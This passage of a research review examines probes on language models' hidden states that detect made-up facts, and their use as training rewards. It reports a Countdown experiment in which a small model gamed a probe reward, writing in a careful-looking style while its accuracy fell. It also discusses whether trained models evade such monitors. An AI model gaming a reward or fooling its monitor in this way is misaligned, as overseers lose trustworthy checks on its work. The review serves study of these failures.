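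The false alarm rate is uncertain too. In the example, the LoRA probe flags 72% of the 287 entities labelled false, which is 207. At most 161 of those are really false, so at least 46 are sound. The probe also flags 10% of the 674 entities labelled sound, which is about 67. That makes at least 113 false alarms among 800 sound entities, a rate of at least 14% instead of the reported 10%.

### Transfer to other answers, models and tasks

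A linear probe trained only on long answers scored less than 0.05 lower in AUROC on TriviaQA than one trained on trivia. A probe trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than one trained on long answers, however many trivia examples it had. Most of the probes described so far were trained on short answers or single statements, so their scores probably overstate how well they would do on long answers.

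The researchers also tested probes on each of five models as it read the other models' answers. The AUROCs were typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own answers. As with the reading models described earlier, these probes can't depend mainly on the writer's processing mode. They may use the reading model's knowledge of the subject, which would explain why probes on larger models did better on every model's answers. Larger models also have more LoRA weights to train, though, which could explain the same result.

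A detector's signal may also come from the wording of the text. Made-up citations or statistics may have a recognisable style that a reader with no knowledge of the subject could learn to spot. Obeso and colleagues compared their probes with measures of uncertainty and with the model's own judgement, but not with a classifier that uses only the text.

The transfer to mathematics is surprising because the probes were trained only on factual questions. A solution's score is its highest token score. This maximum tends to rise with length, and harder problems tend to have longer solutions, so length may explain part of the result. On Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy did slightly better than the linear probe (0.852 versus 0.845).

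### Other studies of long answers

In *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B answer 200 LongFact prompts, split the answers into separate claims and labelled each claim using Google search. Token probability and entropy predicted correctness no better than guessing, even when calculated only from the tokens naming entities.

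Obeso and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.76 from the same two signals on Llama 3.1 8B. The difference from Qin and colleagues' results may come from the unit of text. Obeso and colleagues took the least certain token of each entity in the original answer, while Qin and colleagues scored rewritten claims. Qin and colleagues suggest that a claim's probability mostly reflects how the model would phrase it, and a rewritten claim can be phrased in many ways. They also show their main result as histograms, which can overlap heavily even when the AUROC is 0.7.

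Trained detectors agree better with factual correctness. Qin and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of correct claims that the detector passes. On LongFact, their probe reached 74.4% and a fine-tuned model 76.1%. Training the fine-tuned model to answer related questions and explain its verdicts raised its score to 79.6%. Their test set has only about 270 claims, so a two-point gap means little, but the methods ranked in the same order on all four models they tried. Obeso and colleagues' linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 59% of false entities at a 10% false alarm rate, a balanced accuracy of 74%, and their LoRA probe reached 79%.

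Qin and colleagues also had Llama 3 8B reason step by step before judging each claim. This method required no training and reached a balanced accuracy of 74.9%, about the same as the probe's.

Han, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, also split answers into claims and fed each claim to a model separately. They trained their probes on LongFact and tested them on biographies. The AUROC rose slowly with model size, from 0.73 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to 0.76 for one with 405 billion. On text by GPT-4o mini, probes on the same Llama models scored 0.62 to 0.71. These scores match those of sampling methods that need up to 100 times as much computation, but they are well below 0.87. Han and colleagues used far less training data (as few as 25 topics) and ran their probes on restated claims instead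 of the original answer. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

### Invented names and false relations

A model's hidden states can clearly show that an invented name is unfamiliar, as Ferrando and colleagues found with film titles. But a false relation between real things may contain nothing unfamiliar. For example, Han and colleagues tested the false claim that Alexander Vovin, a scholar of Japanese, was a fellow of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Vovin and the academy are both real, and the probe estimated a 0.48 probability that the claim was true.

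Detection is also harder when a false claim comes after the name it concerns. If a sentence names a real senator and then falsely says that he blocked a treaty, the hidden states at his name can't reflect the error. Claude sometimes dealt with this by labelling a whole phrase, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", but the median labelled span is only five tokens long.

The probes must use more than familiarity, because they did about as well on dates as on names of people and organisations. Every year exists, so a wrong date is always a false relation. A model that doesn't know a date usually has to guess, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday, and the guess may be detectable in the hidden states.

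The hardest errors to detect are probably real names and dates that the model strongly but wrongly associates with the subject, such as Chicago with Obama. Obeso and colleagues don't report separate scores for invented entities and misplaced real ones, but Claude wrote a short reason for each label, so the errors would be fairly easy to sort into these two groups.

### Selective answering in practice

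Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping a model mid-answer on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. They replaced the answer with an abstention as soon as any token scored above a threshold. The table converts their percentages for Llama 3.3 70B, at a threshold of 0.5, into counts per 1,000 questions.

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the probe | 212 | 549 | 239 |
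| With the probe | 96 | 95 | 809 |

The probe removes 83% of the wrong answers, but it also removes 55% of the correct ones, and half of the remaining answers are still wrong. On the other four models, the loss of correct answers ranges from 46% to 71%. Obeso and colleagues call this trade-off impractical.

If the scores of correct and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, these rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.72, far below the 0.98 on TriviaQA. The TriviaQA test left out every question the model answered correctly only some of the time. SimpleQA keeps those questions, and Llama gets most of its attempts wrong, so recognising a hard question helps much less.

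### Probes as a training reward

A detector can also help train the model. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried this with Gemma 3 12B at Goodfire, an interpretability research company. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a high reward. Checking every output by web search would be very expensive, so they paid for one large set of checks, trained probes on the results and used the probes' scores as the reward.

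Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted and checked about 5 million entities from 76,849 of Gemma's answers. It labelled 23% of them unsupported and could not settle another 12%, so the 20% assumed in the example above is realistic. The system then works in four steps:

1. A probe finds where each entity begins and ends.
2. Another probe estimates whether the entity is false.
3. If the estimate is at least 0.7, Gemma keeps, corrects or withdraws the detail and writes a short passage saying so.
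4. Separate probes for corrections and withdrawals grade the passage, and the grade forms the main part of the reward.

The probe in step 2 had an AUROC of 0.94, and the other three had 0.88. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search as the reward would have cost at least $344,000 for the first 300 training steps, compared with about $3,800 for the probes.

The headline result of 58% fewer hallucinations includes corrections inserted while the model writes. The next table gives averages per answer, calculated from the paper's full results. The last column also counts true details that the model wrongly withdrew or changed.

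| | False details written | Left after corrections | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | 17.5 | – |
| Original model with inserted corrections | 13.0 | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained model alone | 15.8 | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model with inserted corrections | 9.6 | 7.4 | 58% |

Training alone removed a tenth of the false details, while the monitor and inserted corrections removed nearly a third without training. Most of that gain came from the model being more careful and making fewer claims in the rest of the answer after a correction. In the trained model, checkable details fell from about 64 to 59 per answer. The last row also uses the best of 32 candidate corrections, which adds about one percentage point.

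Training also made the model too quick to accept the monitor's flags. When the monitor wrongly flagged a true detail, the original model kept it in 29% to 44% of cases, but the trained model almost never did, because the reward gave no credit for keeping a detail. The monitor raised only about one false alarm per answer, and the 58% already accounts for these, but a less precise monitor would do more harm. In about 3% of answers, an early mistaken correction disrupted the rest of the answer. In one about the Supreme Court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model ended up repeatedly denying that it knew of any such case.

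### Whether the gain is real

The evaluation labels were not independent of the training labels, because Gemini labelled the entities used to train the probes and also counted the false details and graded the corrections in the final test, with the same prompts and tools. If Gemini tends to reject obscure but true details, the probes will learn to flag them and the model will learn to withdraw them, and this will count as improvement in the test. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand, but they report no rate of agreement. A test with different labellers, preferably people, would be much more convincing.

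The evidence that the probes still worked after training is stronger. The monitor caught 62% of the false details in the original model's answers and 61% in the trained model's, with about the same number of false alarms. With corrections inserted, it caught 56%. This is a fairly mild test because the training did not directly reward evading the monitor.

The probes that supplied the reward faced a harder test, because the model had a reason to exploit their mistakes. By Gemini's grading, the share of flagged errors that the model properly corrected or withdrew rose from 17% to 52%. This grading is separate from the probes' own scores, although the probes were trained on Gemini's labels. About two thirds of the successes were withdrawals, which are easier than corrections because the model only has to admit that it is unsure.

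Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. Goodfire's web summary, *Features as Rewards*, argues that the model being trained can therefore earn a reward only through the text it writes, not by rearranging its own hidden states. But the model can still learn to write text that scores well without being true.

### A reward that the model learned to exploit

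In a Stanford course project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A program can check every solution exactly. A linear probe on the model's hidden states distinguished correct solutions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

The probe's score then served as the only reward. Over 100 training steps, the average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 while the share of correct solutions fell from 57% to 32%. When training started from an earlier, weaker version of the model, accuracy fell from 30% to 17%. The weaker model learned to write in the style of a careful solution, with phrases such as "Let me analyze this step by step". All of its solutions contained at least three of seven such markers, compared with 15% of those from a model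 trained with the exact checker. In the probe's training data, this style correlated with correct answers.

The two studies differ in too many ways to tell why their results were opposite. Yeung and Ramaswamy ran their probe on a copy of the model that they kept updating during training, while Goodfire ran its probe on a fixed copy. Goodfire also used a much larger model, gave no reward to vague or unreadable text, and rewarded short corrections instead of whole answers.

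The collapse was obvious in Countdown because its answers can be checked exactly. Goodfire's only checker is Gemini, so a writing style that misled both Gemini and the probes would look like success.

Yeung and Ramaswamy found that the probe was very useful when the model was not being trained against it. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 solutions raised accuracy from 55% to 67%, and answering only the half of the problems with the highest scores raised it to 98%. Multiplying the probe's score by the exact checker's score also avoided the collapse, because a wrong solution could earn at most 0.1. But for factual claims, the nearest equivalent of the exact checker is a web search, which the probes are supposed to make unnecessary.

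### Monitors alongside a stronger checker

Obeso and colleagues don't consider their probes reliable enough for production. Prasad and colleagues suggest a cascade, in which a probe that needs little compute checks everything and passes uncertain cases to a checker that needs more. They cite recent work that pairs probes with more capable models, including a paper on production-ready probes for Google's Gemini and another on defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards.

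Goodfire's monitor gives an idea of how well a cascade could catch factual errors. On the trained model's answers without inserted corrections, it has a precision of 88% and flags about 11 of the 64 details in each answer. Searching the web for only those 11 would avoid about five searches in six, and the search could clear most of the false alarms. But 39% of the false details would go unflagged and never be checked. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them but require more searches, and an unnecessary search does much less harm than withholding a correct answer.
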